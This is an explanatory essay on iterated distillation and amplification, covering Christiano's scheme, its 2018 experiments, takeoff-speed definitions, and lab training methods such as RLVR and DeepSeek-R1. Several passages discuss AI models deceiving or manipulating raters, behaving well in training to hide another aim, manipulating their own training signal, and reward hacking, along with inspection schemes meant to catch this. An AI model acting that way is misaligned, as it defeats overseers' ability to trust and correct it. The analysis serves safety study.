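# Iterated distillation and amplification as the AI labs' training plan, and whether it fits continuous progress

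## The two questions and the ideas behind them

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a scheme for training artificial intelligence that the researcher Paul Christiano proposed in the 2010s, in the hope of building very strong systems that still do what people want. Developers let a model use far more computation than usual on each answer, train a new model to reach the same answers with much less, and repeat. The idea drew new attention after September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Such a model does better with more computation per answer, and the first step of IDA relies on the same effect.

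Are the AI labs (the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the strongest models) doing IDA? If they are, should we expect AI to improve gradually? A lab's terminology does little to settle the first question. The developer Deep Cogito uses the name IDA for the method behind its Cogito v1 model, which Clay (2025) describes in *Personal Interpretation of Cogito Trained with Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA)*, but a lab that never uses the term could be running the same loop. The second question is ambiguous because "gradually" can mean smoothly or slowly, and progress can be smooth without being slow.

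### How developers make a language model

Developers begin work on a language model with pre-training. They take a neural network, in effect a very long formula with up to about a trillion adjustable numbers called parameters, and feed it text from the web, books and code. At each point in the text, the network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to make the true next token more likely. After some trillions of tokens, the network has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of skill. But it only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

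Post-training turns this into an assistant. In fine-tuning, developers continue the next-token training on a much smaller collection of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and the training raises the probability of whatever led to high scores. The scores may come from people, another model, or an automatic check, such as running code the model wrote. Unlike fine-tuning, reinforcement learning therefore doesn't need anyone to supply good answers, as long as there is a way to recognise them.

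Once people start using the model, a different bill arrives. Inference compute is the computing power that a model uses when it answers, as opposed to what its developer spent on training. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives a rough formula for the lifetime total:

total compute ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I

N is the number of parameters, D the number of pre-training tokens, d the number of questions people ask the model, and I the number of tokens it writes per answer. The essay's estimates for a model of GPT-4's class are about 10¹² for N, 10¹³ for D and 10³ for I. Pre-training then takes about 10²⁵ units of compute and a single answer about 10¹⁵, so after ten billion questions, answering has used more compute than pre-training.

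Now suppose the developer wants much longer answers, a million tokens each. Answering ten thousand hard problems would add 10²² units of compute, a thousandth of what pre-training used. Answering ten billion customers' questions would take a thousand times as much compute as pre-training. It is therefore appealing to use long reasoning on a limited set of problems inside the lab, then train a model to manage without the long working.

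Longer working only helps if the model can make use of it. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, typically by reinforcement learning, to write out long working before it answers. With o1, OpenAI became the first leading company to sell access to one. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* notes that o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in inference compute. Forethought estimates that ten times the inference compute often helps about as much as three to ten times the pre-training compute. The gains are largest on tasks with objectively checkable answers and on tasks that would take a person a long time. Many techniques stop improving results beyond a certain amount of compute, although labs were already raising that limit quickly. For example, OpenAI showed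 o3, o1's successor, using 10,000 times the compute of its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

### The training loop and the research loop

AI can help make better AI in two different ways. One is the training loop, in which a model uses more computation to reach better answers (its amplified output), and its successor trains on those answers. The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind introduced in 2017.

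Its network took in a board position and output a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. DeepMind had two copies play 25,000 games against each other. Both copies chose their moves using a search program, which called the network thousands of times to explore moves and countermoves. The network played better with search than alone, but used much more computation. Further training then moved the network's move probabilities towards those the search had produced, and its estimates of the winner towards the actual results. The improved network made the search better, and the cycle repeated. According to Forethought, when progress stopped, the system had an Elo rating (a scale computed from wins and losses) of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s, so the network had reached roughly professional strength even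 without search.

A language-model version might have a reasoning model write many proofs or programs, throw out those that fail a check, and train the next model on the rest. People disagree about whether the labs do this and whether it counts as iterated distillation and amplification in Christiano's sense.

In the research loop, AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, and their own answers need not become training data. One example is PostTrainBench, a test Clark describes in *ImportAI 449*. The testers give a coding agent (a model that can write and run programs by itself) a small pre-trained model and a target benchmark, and the agent has to do the post-training. The test used four small models and seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, programming and medical questions, among other things. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the first round, scored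 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the models before post-training and 51.1% for human teams who had post-trained the same models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 9.9% in September 2025, and newer models have since replaced both, so the 23.2% is best read as an early result in a trend.

People often cite evidence about one loop as evidence about the other, partly because the term "recursive self-improvement" can refer to both. Forethought suggests that IDA on language models would arguably count. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a debate transcript, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses the term for an AI that redesigns itself, with access to its own source code and the ability to experiment on copies of itself.

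The two loops are different. AlphaGo Zero did no AI research; people designed its network, search and training procedure. A good score on PostTrainBench shows that an agent has some engineering skill, but not whether a model keeps improving when it trains on its own best answers or stalls after two rounds. The loops can improve each other, since a good enough research agent might find a better way to run the training loop. But when Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, they mean feedback from automating AI research. Their conclusion doesn't support the claim that IDA overcomes them.

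### What "takeoff" and "slow" mean

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) describes takeoff roughly as AI going from a small influence in the world to an overwhelming one. It also gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's durations for each kind of takeoff: decades or centuries for a slow one, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one.

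*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) instead proposed a test based on economic growth. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. AI Impacts reads "complete" to mean that the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling begins. The same pattern should hold at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

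A slow takeoff, on this definition, is still much faster than current growth. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3% a year, while doubling in four years takes about 19% a year. A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling starts when AI output equals human output. If each is 1 at that point, the total goes from 2 to 4 over the next year as AI output goes from 1 to 3. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 of human output, so the total rose from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years. A little ordinary growth in human output makes that a full doubling, so AI output that triples every year just qualifies as a slow takeoff.

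Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy defines takeoff speed differently, as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gave a 50% chance that this would take less than three years. When he measured from 20% to 100% of AI research and development instead, the chance fell to about 30%.

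Continuous progress means capability that rises, at whatever speed, without large jumps above the earlier trend, and none of the definitions above quite captures this. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by extending the past trend and counting how many years of past progress the new advance was worth. If a score has been rising by two points a year and one system adds twenty, that is a ten-year jump. AI Impacts admits that extending the trend takes judgment, and people looking at the same record can disagree. World output over the last 10,000 years fits a single accelerating curve, so it can be called continuous, but on a scale of millennia the Industrial Revolution still seems to come out of nowhere. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls curves like this "continuous, but fast".

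Progress can therefore be continuous and fast, or discontinuous and slow. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* collects historical cases that each side often cites. A later Astral Codex Ten post on Davidson's model uses Mount Everest to illustrate the combination people most often miss, progress that is continuous and fast. The mountain's face is continuous, with no point much higher than the point a millimetre away, but you still would not want to ski down it. In the table below, "slow" and "fast" refer to calendar time, not to Christiano's test.

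| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Smooth** | British output through the Industrial Revolution, which Astral Codex Ten presents as one even curve | Davidson's forecast, in which AI goes from 20% to 100% of jobs in about three years without a break, as Astral Codex Ten summarises it |
| **Jumpy** | World output from 4000 to 3000 BC, which by the estimates that AI Impacts used doubled in 1,000 years after never having doubled in 4,000 | The nuclear bomb, which in the example from Astral Codex Ten went from impossible to city-killing in a day |

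The ancient case is odd and its records are thin, but it shows that the four-to-one ratio in Christiano's test measures abruptness rather than speed. Scaled up to millennia, the test classes the ancient doubling as faster than a slow takeoff, even though it took a thousand years. Speed enters the test only through the choice of four years and one year. Some cases can also count as fast or slow depending on the timescale used. The roughly seven million years of intermediate steps between chimpanzees and humans seem slow, but Astral Codex Ten points out that, as a share of animal evolution since the Cambrian, they correspond to about one year of the history of AI.

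People have wasted a good deal of argument on the word "slow". Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, complains that newcomers take "slow takeoff" to mean "it will take longer", when a smooth takeoff might well arrive sooner because AI starts contributing to its own development earlier. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp". The same confusion came up in the comments on *COT Scaling implies slower takeoff speeds*, a post about models that write out their reasoning (COT stands for chain of thought). One commenter asked whether the title should say "smoother", since a new way to improve models surely shortens the wait. Another objected that "continuous" does not imply a long gap between expert-level and far superhuman AI either.

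### Who holds which view

The pseudonymous writer Gwern thinks the labs do something very similar to IDA. Willison (2025) quotes Gwern as saying that the main use of a model like o1 is to produce training data for the next model. Others think the labs mostly use reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked automatically, and that this is not what Christiano had in mind. In early 2025, Forethought called IDA a plausible route for language models but said it was unsure the method would work.

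Christiano expects AI progress to be smooth, with plenty of warning, though according to Astral Codex Ten he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky expects the economy to grow at an ordinary rate until a sudden catastrophe. Davidson expects progress to be both smooth and fast. AI Impacts finds none of the arguments for a large jump convincing but treats the question as open.

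Opinions about speed vary just as widely. In the scenario *AI 2027*, superhuman AI has a larger effect than the Industrial Revolution within a decade. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do almost any intellectual work, corresponds to no clear threshold and will have no immediate impact on the world. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a picture between these two, in which shortages of compute hold back AI, factories and regulation hold back its use, and takeoff takes decades.

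## What Christiano proposed

Any training method needs some way to tell how well a model is doing. In Go, a program can count the score, and for recognising handwritten digits, people can label the pictures. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither works, such as setting economic policy, designing a transit system and managing the security of a large computer network. Nobody can do these tasks well enough to give a model good demonstrations, or take in enough information to judge its attempts. Developers could wait to see how a transit system turns out, but the results would take about ten years.

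Instead, developers often measure something that usually goes along with what they want. Satisfaction ratings, for example, are easy to collect and give some idea of whether a product is good for its users. But if reinforcement learning pushes a model hard enough towards high ratings, the model may learn to deceive or manipulate the people who give them.

Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes a trade-off between training a model to imitate people and training it to maximise a reward. Imitation produces a model that mostly behaves like a person but won't become much better than one. A model that is free to find its own way to a high reward can surpass people, but the reward only approximates what they care about. Christiano proposed keeping the imitation and improving what the model imitates.

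### The algorithm

The scheme involves a person, H, and a model, X, that answers questions. H receives a question, Q, that may be too hard for X. H poses a subquestion, Q₁, and a copy of X gives an answer, A₁. H does this several times, then uses the subanswers to write a final answer, A. Christiano and his co-authors write Amplify^H(X) for the combination of H and several copies of X. This step is amplification, which generally means getting better answers from a model by putting more work into each one.

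Then comes distillation: developers train X to give the answer A when it sees only the question Q, without subquestions or any help from H. Now X is a little better, so the copies that H consults are better too, and H can use them to answer harder questions. In this notation, the algorithm repeats a single line:

X ← Distill(Amplify^H(X))

The training objective is ordinary too. If D is the collection of questions and p_X(A | Q) is the probability that X assigns to answer A, training adjusts X to minimise

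the average over Q from D of −log p_X(A | Q), where A is the answer from Amplify^H(X).

This is next-token training, as in pre-training, except that the amplified system supplies the text. The formula doesn't measure whether A is correct.

Asking a person for every training example would take too much human time, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate H's share of the work. H′ only has to choose subquestions and combine the answers, which should take much less data than learning whole tasks. Four processes run at the same time: H answers some questions with X's help, H′ trains on the records, H′ and X together answer many more questions, and X trains on those answers. H′ has to keep learning because the subanswers H works with change as X changes.

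A small example, adapted from one of the tasks in the 2018 paper, uses a list that shows where a counter moves from each of eight squares: 1→5, 5→2, 2→7, 7→3, 3→8, 8→4, 4→6 and 6→1. Where does a counter that starts on square 1 land after four moves? X can see the whole list, but H can look up only one move at a time.

| | Question | Subquestions and answers | Answer X trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
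| **Round 1** | Two moves from 1? | One move from 1? 5. One move from 5? 2. (H looks up both.) | 2 |
| **Round 2** | Four moves from 1? | Two moves from 1? 2. Two moves from 2? 3. (X answers both.) | 3 |

At first X answers at random, so H has to work without its help. X trains on many two-move questions about different lists until it can answer them in one step. In the second round, H gets the four-move answer by asking X two questions, and X then learns to answer four-move questions directly. By asking two four-move questions, H could then work out eight moves. The number of moves X can handle doubles each round, although H never does more than a few simple steps. In practice the rounds overlap, since all four processes run continuously.

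X doesn't have to follow H's steps and may end up using a quite different method, because developers use H's subquestions only to produce training data and then discard them.

For the transit system, H might ask which of two designs is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. A copy of X that gets the cost question could go through the same procedure, with subquestions about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. H then has to decide how much a shorter journey is worth, or how much risk is acceptable. The hope is that X picks up these value judgements from H's answers while it learns to do the analysis.

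The method relies on one main assumption, that a person with several copies of X can do better than a single copy. The collaboration can be very inefficient, because X still has something to learn even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one. The copies can also work one after another, and they don't have the rivalries that human coworkers can have.

Christiano compared the scheme to AlphaGo Zero in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), and the two loops are very similar. But AlphaGo Zero's search aims at winning, which the rules of Go define. In Christiano's scheme, a good answer is defined only by how H divides questions and combines subanswers.

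### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the algorithm on five small computational tasks. In one, X had to apply a permutation (a rule like the list of moves above) up to 63 times to one of 64 items. In the others, X had to find the value of a variable at the end of a chain of definitions, add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern, find the shortest path between two points in a network, and find the label attached to a group of connected points. A computer can easily work out the correct answers, which the experimenters used to check X's performance but not to train it.

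The experimenters replaced the human, H, with a program that divided up each kind of question, and H′ learned to imitate the program. For comparison, they trained a model with ordinary supervised learning, on questions paired with correct answers.

Iterated amplification solved all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown. It needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, because H′ and X had to produce each answer before X could train on it. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. With amplification, the experimenters consulted the program standing in for H far fewer times, from 6,000 for the chain of definitions to 24,000 for the shortest path. A person in H's place could manage that many consultations, though it would be a lot of work, but could not provide tens of millions of answers.

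The experimenters also tracked how errors build up. X was always less accurate than Amplify^H′(X), which it was imitating. Amplify^H′(X) was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than X was at the level below, because it needed several correct subanswers to get one answer right. On these tasks the losses were small enough for X to keep improving. The experimenters started with problems of size 8 and increased the size, up to 64, whenever X could predict at least 85% of its training answers.

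This is decent evidence that the loop can be stable when nobody supplies correct answers, which was far from obvious, since X is in effect learning from a teacher made mostly of copies of itself. But the experimenters chose tasks they knew how to divide, and their program always divided them properly. The paper says explicitly that the experiments don't shed light on the harder question of whether people can do this for transit systems. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement that went with the paper, explains that real people would have introduced complications and the team planned to involve them later.

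The experiments also left out natural language. They trained X only to predict answers, whereas Christiano and his co-authors expected many important applications to use the amplified system to score X's attempts in reinforcement learning. The collection of questions, D, was ready-made. For a real task, somebody would have to put it together, including all the subquestions H might ask as well as the questions people care about.

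### Can people divide up hard problems?

Factored cognition means solving a problem by repeatedly dividing it into smaller parts, which separate workers solve without seeing the whole. OpenAI gives the example of defending a computer network. A person could split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Further splitting would eventually produce questions that anyone with some training can answer, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

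After the 2018 experiments, a non-profit called Ought tried this with people. In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's doubts about the scheme, Christiano wrote that breaking questions into pieces was a relatively easy form of amplification and would probably work with the models of the time. But in *Capability amplification* (2019), he said that amplifying a model's capabilities looked less tractable than the other problems in his research programme.

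Some work seems hard to divide into smaller tasks. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) asks whether any number of people consulting each other could replace one person's flash of insight. If some important problems need such insights, a model trained with iterated distillation and amplification would be worse at them than one trained another way, and developers would have a reason to use the other model.

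Yudkowsky made the same worry more specific. He asked how any number of workers could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that requires calculus, if each of them knew only arithmetic, could learn algebra within a day, and stopped work for good when the day ended. He could see them carrying out the steps of a larger program that understands calculus, but then they would have no idea what the program was doing. Christiano replied that they disagreed about how far thinking can be divided, and that the way to settle this was to find simple tasks on which their intuitions differ and run the experiment. He also pointed out that human organisations often do much better than any of their members. That is a fair point, but members of an organisation can spend years learning a subject, rather than the single day Yudkowsky gave his workers.

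HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is Christiano's idealized version of the scheme, without limits on time or computation. In 2016 he described it as a person, Hugh, with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. If each person asks ten subquestions, the sixth level down has a million people. Hubinger shows that a model trained to imitate Amplify^H(X) approaches HCH in the limit of infinite data, model size and training time.

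HCH is useful because it separates questions about people from questions about training. If a tree of people with unlimited time would give bad or dangerous answers, perfect training would only reproduce them. One of the conditions Cotra lists for IDA is that, above some threshold of general ability, a person with enough time, memory and assistants of similar ability can eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could. At least some people also have to be above that threshold. This is a very strong assumption that nobody has shown to be true.

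Yudkowsky doubted that amplification would work even for people with unlimited patience, and used Go as an example. Suppose a network plays somewhat better when it runs for longer. You could train a second network to reproduce the first one's state after 100 steps, run it for another 200 and repeat. But if the original network eventually settles on a mediocre move, running it longer won't help, and without an outside score you won't be able to detect the mistake. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he thought that people who think for long enough will reach good enough answers.

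A real system has to replace Hugh's perfect machine with a learning algorithm, and the result can't be more capable than that algorithm. Christiano wrote that he didn't know whether it would even be as capable, and he suspected it wouldn't be when the model only predicts what a person would say.

### Why it might be safe

The argument for safety has the form of a mathematical induction:

1. The first model is trustworthy.
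2. If X is trustworthy, then Amplify^H(X) is too.
3. If Amplify^H(X) is trustworthy, then so is the model that trains on its answers.

If all three hold, every later model is trustworthy, however capable it becomes. "Trustworthy" here means that a model tries to do what its operators want and never tries to harm or manipulate them, though it can still make mistakes. Christiano never claimed to have proved this, and wrote in 2017 that he didn't know whether anyone could fully formalise the argument.

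In Cotra's version, the first model learns to imitate a person who does the task. Yudkowsky thought that exact imitation would avoid many of the usual dangers of reinforcement learning, because a perfect copy of a decent person is also decent. But he argued that imitating someone exactly would take more ability than outperforming them. People are much cleverer than pocket calculators but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Any AI that could imitate a person this well would already be dangerous, and developers would need to make it trustworthy before they could use the scheme.

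Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible, and said he didn't rely on it. His first model would be well below human level, much like the systems that already existed. It could perform badly in many ways, as long as it wasn't working towards something its operators didn't want. I think this is a good answer to the objection about the first model, although it means the other two steps have to achieve more.

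Amplifying trustworthy assistants may not produce a trustworthy system, because a group of them can do harm that none of them intends. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives the example of an operator who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants proposes to increase views, and another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, does so by counting each view three times. Yudkowsky argues more abstractly that if good people carry out the individual steps of a computer program that none of them understands, their goodness has no effect on what the program does.

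Christiano replied that he had never argued a system must be safe because its parts are. He thought a system starts to work against its operators because something in it is optimising for the wrong thing. He wanted to build weak assistants that don't optimise for the wrong thing, combine them without introducing such optimisation, and repeat. How to combine them safely was still an open problem.

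Another difficulty is that small error rates compound. Suppose an answer depends on ten yes-or-no subquestions, and each copy of X is right 80% of the time. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Christiano's remedy, reliability amplification, is to put each subquestion to several copies and combine their answers. With a majority vote among eleven copies, each subanswer is right about 98.8% of the time, and the chance of getting all ten right rises to about 89%. This calculation assumes that the copies make mistakes independently, but a strangely worded question that confuses one copy will probably confuse all eleven. Christiano therefore also proposed security amplification, which aims to reduce the number of inputs that can make the whole system go wrong, for example by showing each copy only a small, simple piece of the problem.

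The scheme needs the distilled model to be as trustworthy as its teacher. Training makes the model behave like its teacher on the training questions, but it might behave differently on others. In the worst case, a model behaves well during training because it has worked out that this serves some other aim. Yudkowsky pointed out that it is much easier to check that something does what you want than to check that it does nothing else. You can test whether a program solves a Rubik's cube without discovering that it also uses the computer's memory to send out phone signals. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* called distillation the hardest part of the scheme to make safe. Christiano likewise thought the largest technical uncertainty was whether training could reliably avoid bad behaviour in general.

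His answer was to have the amplified system inspect each new model as well as train it. The new model should be stronger than the previous one but weaker than the amplified system, which *Paul's research agenda FAQ* compares to taking two steps forward and one step back. Because the amplified system is stronger, it can pick some of the new model's actions at random, demand a full explanation and impose a large penalty if it finds anything subversive. Thorough checks take a lot of resources, but they can be rare if the penalty is large enough, as with tax audits.

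Hubinger isn't sure that the inspector would catch a deceptive model. A model can become stronger than the system it imitates if it finds a more compact way to do the same work, and the scheme needs some of this to keep the amount of computation practical. Even for a weaker model, hiding a deception might be easier than detecting it would be for the inspector. The inspector also needs some way to see how a model reaches its decisions, which was a major unsolved problem in Christiano's programme.

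The operator's wishes could become badly distorted over many rounds, as they might if passed down a chain of a hundred assistants. Christiano hoped to pass on something simpler than a full set of values, which he called corrigibility. Roughly, a corrigible model leaves people in control and checks with them when it is unsure what they would approve of. He thought that a somewhat corrigible model would want to become more so, and that later rounds would therefore repair some of the damage. He would be far more pessimistic about the whole programme if this turned out to be wrong.

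The training loop in Christiano's proposal makes the models more capable, but the safety argument also depends on the inspections and the protection against unusual inputs. The FAQ calls it a common misconception that he just wanted to apply AlphaGo Zero's loop to an assistant. In 2017 Christiano put the chance that the basic strategy would eventually work for the best systems of one important kind at "perhaps as high as 50%".

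### Does the scheme need gradual progress?

Iterated distillation and amplification depends, in one sense, on continuous progress. The inspector has to be stronger than the model it inspects, so a model must not improve too much in a single round. Christiano expected this to be manageable. He argued that before anyone trains an AI with an IQ of 200, there can be a trustworthy one with an IQ of 199 to help. He also argued that ability should rise almost continuously during training, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, works in small steps.

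To some extent developers can also make progress gradual. If they train a series of separate models, they can stop each one before it gets too far ahead of its predecessor. Christiano thought it would be more practical to train a single model that learns continuously and helps supervise itself. But he warned that this would make it harder to keep the improvement gradual, and that the model might learn to manipulate its own training signal. The 2018 experiments used something close to this version, but they could not have seriously tested its safety.

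Christiano's proposal does not require progress to be slow. When another writer suggested that the rounds might take anywhere from seconds to millennia, Christiano replied that they should happen in parallel with ordinary training and take exactly as long. In a month-long training run, a model could pass through every level from weak to superhuman, with a slightly stronger inspector at each point. This speed would not weaken the safety argument, but the change might seem sudden to people outside the lab.

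Developers also have to want to use the scheme. Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the 2018 paper, guessed that Yudkowsky would object that training a long series of trustworthy models is probably too slow and expensive, so some competitor will build the system with an IQ of 200 directly. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal. He hoped for an extra cost of around 20%, half of it from making training more robust and half from running the amplified system. The amplified system would add only 10% if it cost 1,000 times as much to run as the model but developers consulted it just once for every 10,000 times they ran the model.

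If AI in general improves as smoothly as Christiano expects, the competitive problem becomes easier, since nobody will leap far ahead of the models the scheme produces. But smooth progress is a forecast about the whole field, and the small steps inside a training run don't guarantee it.

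## The view that labs already run this loop

In Christiano's scheme, a person amplifies a model by dividing a question into parts. People who think the labs already do IDA define amplification more widely, as any procedure that uses more resources to get better answers. *AI 2027* lists longer thinking, tools, advice from other AIs, and making many parallel attempts and strictly selecting the best. Distillation is then any training that enables a new model to get the same results with less computation.

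Toby Ord's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes how a lab could do this with a language model. The lab would start with an ordinary chat model such as GPT-4o, let it reason at length before answering, as o1 does, and then train it, or a new network, to give the same final answers without the hidden reasoning. The lab would then repeat these steps with the improved model. The essay lists several ways this could fail. Progress might stop after a few rounds, each round might need a larger network or take too long, and the engineering might take years. The method might also work only for mathematics and programming.

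*AI 2027* makes the stronger claim that early versions of IDA have worked for many years on tasks with clear answers, such as math and coding problems. Its account of IDA on less clear-cut work is a forecast. In the scenario, a fictional lab called OpenBrain discovers a more efficient form of IDA in March 2027, and by then its models can judge such work well enough to train on it too.

### What Gwern inferred from o1

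Gwern made the boldest claim about a particular lab, OpenAI. In a comment that Willison quoted on 16 January 2025, Gwern wrote that every problem o1 solves is now a training example for o3. If o1 reaches the right answer after several failed attempts, OpenAI could cut the dead ends and keep a clean solution. A model trained on many such solutions should identify a workable approach sooner, with less search.

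If Gwern is right, the version of o1 that customers paid for was partly a by-product. The more valuable work would have happened inside OpenAI, where the model could use a lot of computation on problems chosen for training. Customers would see only some of the models in the series, and might not learn how much computation went into producing those models' training data.

Gwern inferred this from outside OpenAI, to explain the quick improvement from o1 to o3 and the optimism of OpenAI's staff, with the precedent of game-playing systems in mind. Gwern also allowed that this kind of training might raise benchmark scores once and then stop helping. Ord mentions similar suggestions that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to train o3, but he doesn't present them as established fact.

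OpenAI could also have got from o1 to o3 by continuing reinforcement learning, without saving any transcripts. This possibility counts less against Gwern's view than it might seem to, because for problems with checkable answers, reinforcement learning is nearly the same as training on saved transcripts of successful attempts.

### Why checked reinforcement learning fits the pattern

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the current model, π, gives answer y to question x, and r(x, y) for the reward that the checker assigns to this answer. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the old model. Training then looks for a new model, π′, that maximises

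average reward of π′ − β × KL(π′ ‖ π)

The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[π′(y|x) / π(y|x)] over the new model's answers. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. The number β sets how large the penalty for drift is.

The best possible new model has a simple formula:

π*(y|x) = π(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

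Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. We can check the formula by solving it for π(y|x) and substituting the result into the penalty. The rewards cancel, which leaves β log Z(x) − β KL(π′ ‖ π*). Training can't change the first term, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π′ equals π*.

Suppose the checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula then multiplies the probability of each correct answer by exp(1/β) and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. A model that was right 20% of the time would be right 40% of the time at β = 1, 97% at β = 0.2 and 99.98% at β = 0.1. With a very small β, π* is essentially the old model restricted to its correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

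A lab can get the same distribution without reinforcement learning by sampling many answers from the old model, discarding the wrong ones, and training a new model to imitate the rest. Sampling and checking amplify the model, and imitation distils the result.

For example, suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 20% of its tries. With eight independent tries and a checker that never makes a mistake, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. The model and checker together do much better than the model alone, but use eight times as much compute. Training aims to make the model succeed that often in one try, without the checker. Even if training only raises the model's success rate to 40%, at least one of eight tries will succeed about 98% of the time, so the next round has more successes to learn from.

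The training examples are all correct, so the calculation doesn't limit the new model to 83%. But the model also has to do well on problems it hasn't seen, and the formula treats every question separately. Whether practice on one problem helps with another depends on the network and the choice of problems.

Tan and Hong (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, prove a related result for single tokens. Suppose a model is halfway through a solution and equally likely to choose either of two next tokens. It succeeds 40% of the time after the first token and never after the second, so its overall chance of success is 20%. If training moves the model halfway towards always choosing the first token, it will choose that token 75% of the time and succeed 30% of the time. If both tokens led to success equally often, changing their probabilities would not improve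 the model's chance of success.

The formula multiplies the old probabilities, so this kind of training can't produce an answer whose probability starts at zero. In practice a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, but it still has to generate the answer during training. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has less than a 1% chance of solving it at least once in eight tries, and about a 63% chance in a thousand. More computation allows more tries and so lets the model solve harder problems, but a problem it never solves provides no training signal.

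Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for RLVR, scores a group of attempts at the same problem by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, and training makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. For a model with a 20% success rate, all eight attempts fail in about one group in six.

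Actual training differs from the calculation. GRPO learns from failures as well as successes, and it limits the size of each update, so one round doesn't take the model all the way to π*. Some developers also drop the penalty. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, leave it out because recent work suggests that it can hurt performance. Without the penalty, the formula no longer has a single best model, since any model that always answers correctly gets the maximum score, and only the limited updates keep the new model close to the old one. These versions use the model's attempts differently, but in all of them the improvement comes from making many attempts and finding out which ones worked.

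### From expert iteration to DeepSeek-R1

The idea is older than reasoning models. In 2017, Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber published expert iteration, a version for board games. A slow search finds good moves, and a fast network learns to predict them. Ord credits them, Christiano and the AlphaGo Zero team with independently discovering the same loop.

In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues brought it to language models with STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. Their model wrote out reasoning for a set of questions with known answers. They kept the reasoning that led to a right answer, fine-tuned the model on it, and used the improved model to write the next round of reasoning. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the right answer and asked it to write reasoning that led there, so that it could also learn from problems it couldn't yet solve.

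DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that publishes its models and much of its method, did something similar on a far larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) came out in the same month as Gwern's comment. The lab first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to an ordinary pre-trained model, without example solutions. An attempt at a mathematics or programming problem earned 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, adds that simple rules checked the attempts by comparing answers or running code, and that the model also got credit for using the right format. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network to judge attempts at this stage because of the risk of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the training signal without doing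 what the signal was meant to measure.

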